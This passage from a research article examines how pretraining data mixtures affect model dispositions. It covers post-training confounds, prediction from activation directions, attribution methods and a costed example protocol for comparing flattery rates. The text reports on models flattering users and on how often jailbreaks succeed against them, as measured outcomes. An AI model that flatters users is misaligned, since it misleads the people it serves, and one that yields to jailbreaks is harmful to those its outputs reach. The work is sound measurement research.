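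Identical post-training does not remove the need for repeat runs. In preliminary results from models with 1.7 billion parameters, the team reported that early comments protected against jailbreaks better than late ones. After readers objected to the lack of error bars, the team added them, and one reader pointed out that the difference did not look statistically significant and came mainly from a single benchmark. On that benchmark, attacks never succeeded against the model without comments and succeeded about 6 percent of the time against the model with late ones. The team replied that the signal was clear even though some intervals overlapped, but later agreed that the claim had been too strong. In the full paper, which covers more benchmarks and a larger model, early comments no longer protect against jailbreaks better than late ones. Error bars that leave out variation between training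 runs would also be too narrow.

A more basic difficulty is that post-training can create the disposition researchers want to trace to pretraining. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed three base models and their instruction-tuned versions on a scale based on surveys of American voters. The base models were mostly near the political centre, but all three tuned versions were close to strong Democrats, even though they came from different developers. If the same post-training recipe pushed every ablation model to one position, it could hide a difference between corpora that a lighter recipe would leave visible.

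Post-training also raises scores by making models better at answering. In the study by Brazilek and Tidmarsh, training on general instruction data with no focus on animals raised a base model's ANIMA score from 10.2 percent to between 17 and 20 percent. A corpus that makes a model easier to instruct could therefore appear to make it more compassionate.

The post-training recipe also affects how large a difference between corpora appears, as it did in the toxicity experiments on Olmo-1B and in Minder and colleagues' AI dilemmas. Developers should therefore use a shortened version of the post-training they plan for the product, and ideally check whether a second recipe ranks the corpora in the same order. Neither step would replace a test after extensive reinforcement learning, which is barely feasible for models this small.

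### Predicting the effect from the text

The cheapest approach would be to predict a disposition from the corpus before training anything on it. One version uses a direction in an existing model's internal activity, such as the one that separates flattering text from plain text. Researchers run samples from each domain through the model and measure how far the activity points in that direction. If *s*ⱼ is the average for domain *j*, the predicted difference between mixtures *p* and *q* is:

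Σⱼ (*p*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ) × *s*ⱼ

In an invented example, forum posts score 0.30 for flattery and textbooks score 0.05. Moving 10 percent of the mixture from forums to textbooks changes the prediction by 0.10 × (0.05 − 0.30) = −0.025. Because the formula is linear in the domains' shares of the mixture, a developer could add it to the Olmix calculation as a limit on flattery. Scoring a million tokens from each of 24 domains with a 7-billion-parameter model would take 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, fewer than training a single Olmix proxy requires.

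The best results so far come from post-training data. Sun and colleagues, for example, predicted how preference training would change Olmo 3's values. *DataShield* (2026) uses internal representations to find fine-tuning examples that make a model less safe. Removing the examples it flagged consistently reduced harmful responses in two models, and the result held when a different model did the grading.

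The comparisons in that study also show that such methods do better than chance. After training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium gave harmful responses on one test 60.4 percent of the time. Filtering out examples at random left the rate unchanged, while LARF, a rival filtering method, cut it to 24.9 percent. Unlike a pretraining corpus, however, a fine-tuning set is small, and each example affects the assistant's replies fairly directly.

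Evidence from earlier stages of training is more limited. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) continued the pretraining of models on text from different domains and looked for features of the text that might explain the resulting personality scores. It measured five features in a sample of 200,000 tokens, including the share of commands, sentence length and how impersonal the writing is. These features take little computation to measure, but each domain supplies only one data point, and domains also differ in subject matter. A link between commands and personality could therefore easily reflect something else about the text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) similarly compares the political stance of training documents with that of models, and has the same difficulty establishing causes.

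Attribution methods, such as the influence functions that Coalson and colleagues applied to toxicity, trace a behaviour back to the documents that contributed to it. Researchers can check the result by changing the suspected documents and training again. *Rewriting History* (2025) sets out a procedure for this. In one experiment, the researchers swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mention certain professions, to study why models understand sentences better when a pronoun fits the stereotype. This check can establish a cause, but it requires some of the training compute that prediction was meant to save.

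An accurate prediction about the base model could still mislead a developer about the assistant, because post-training can reverse how two corpora rank, as it did for toxicity. None of these studies predicted how two whole pretraining mixtures would differ after the same post-training. Until someone does, developers can use predictions to choose which mixtures and dispositions to test, but not as a substitute for testing.

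### An example protocol for comparing two mixtures

The following protocol is an illustration, not a published procedure. It compares the flattery rates of models trained on mixtures A and B, and assumes that these rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

1. Before training, fix the test prompts, the grading instructions and the result that will trigger a repeat at larger scale.
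2. Pretrain six models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using three seeds per mixture. This takes about 6,900 H100-hours, or $12,000 at $1.75 an hour.
3. Give all six models the same 100 million tokens of example conversations, taken from the recipe planned for the product.
4. Show each model pairs of replies and ask which one praises the user. Stop if any model scores below 80 percent, because its flattery rate would mean little. Also train a spare copy of one model on flattering conversations and confirm that its scores rise in both test formats.
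5. In the free-text format, collect four replies to each of 2,000 prompts and have a grader mark the flattering ones without knowing which mixture produced them. In the choice format, compare the probabilities that each model gives to a flattering reply and a plain one of similar length.
6. As a capability control, measure mean BPB on questions with correct answers and the share of incoherent replies. If the mixtures differ in coherence, repeat the flattery comparison on prompts that all six models answered coherently.
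7. Repeat the comparison at larger scale if the average free-text flattery rates differ by at least 3 points and the choice format agrees on which mixture flatters more.

With three seeds per mixture, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2 × √(2/3), or 1.6 points. Sampling replies adds little to this, since an estimate from 8,000 replies per model has a standard error of about half a point. The table shows how often the free-text result would reach the threshold.

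| True difference in flattery | Chance of reaching 3 points |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| 2 points | 27% |
| 3 points | 50% |
| 5 points | 89% |

Requiring the two formats to agree would halve the false alarms if their chance errors were independent, and would rarely cause the developer to miss a true difference of 5 points. The threshold is fairly lenient because a false alarm leads only to another experiment. To repeat the comparison, the developer could train one 6.9-billion-parameter model on each mixture for about 40,000 H100-hours. If the true difference were still 5 points and results varied between seeds by the same amount, a single pair of runs would identify the mixture that produces the more flattering model 96 percent of the time, but would give only a rough estimate of the difference.

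If the difference holds up, the developer still has to weigh it against any difference in BPB. A mixture that makes the model slightly more prone to flattery may be worth choosing if the model is much better at everything else, particularly if later training can reduce the flattery.

A protocol like this will miss dispositions that appear only in larger models. For example, Minder and colleagues found a 2-point advantage in AI dilemmas with their smaller models, which would have fallen below the threshold, but a much larger advantage with their bigger ones. To find out how often this happens, the developer could also repeat a random tenth of the comparisons that fall below the threshold, using larger models. Averaged over all the comparisons below the threshold, this would add 4,000 H100-hours per comparison, a little over half the compute used by the six small runs.
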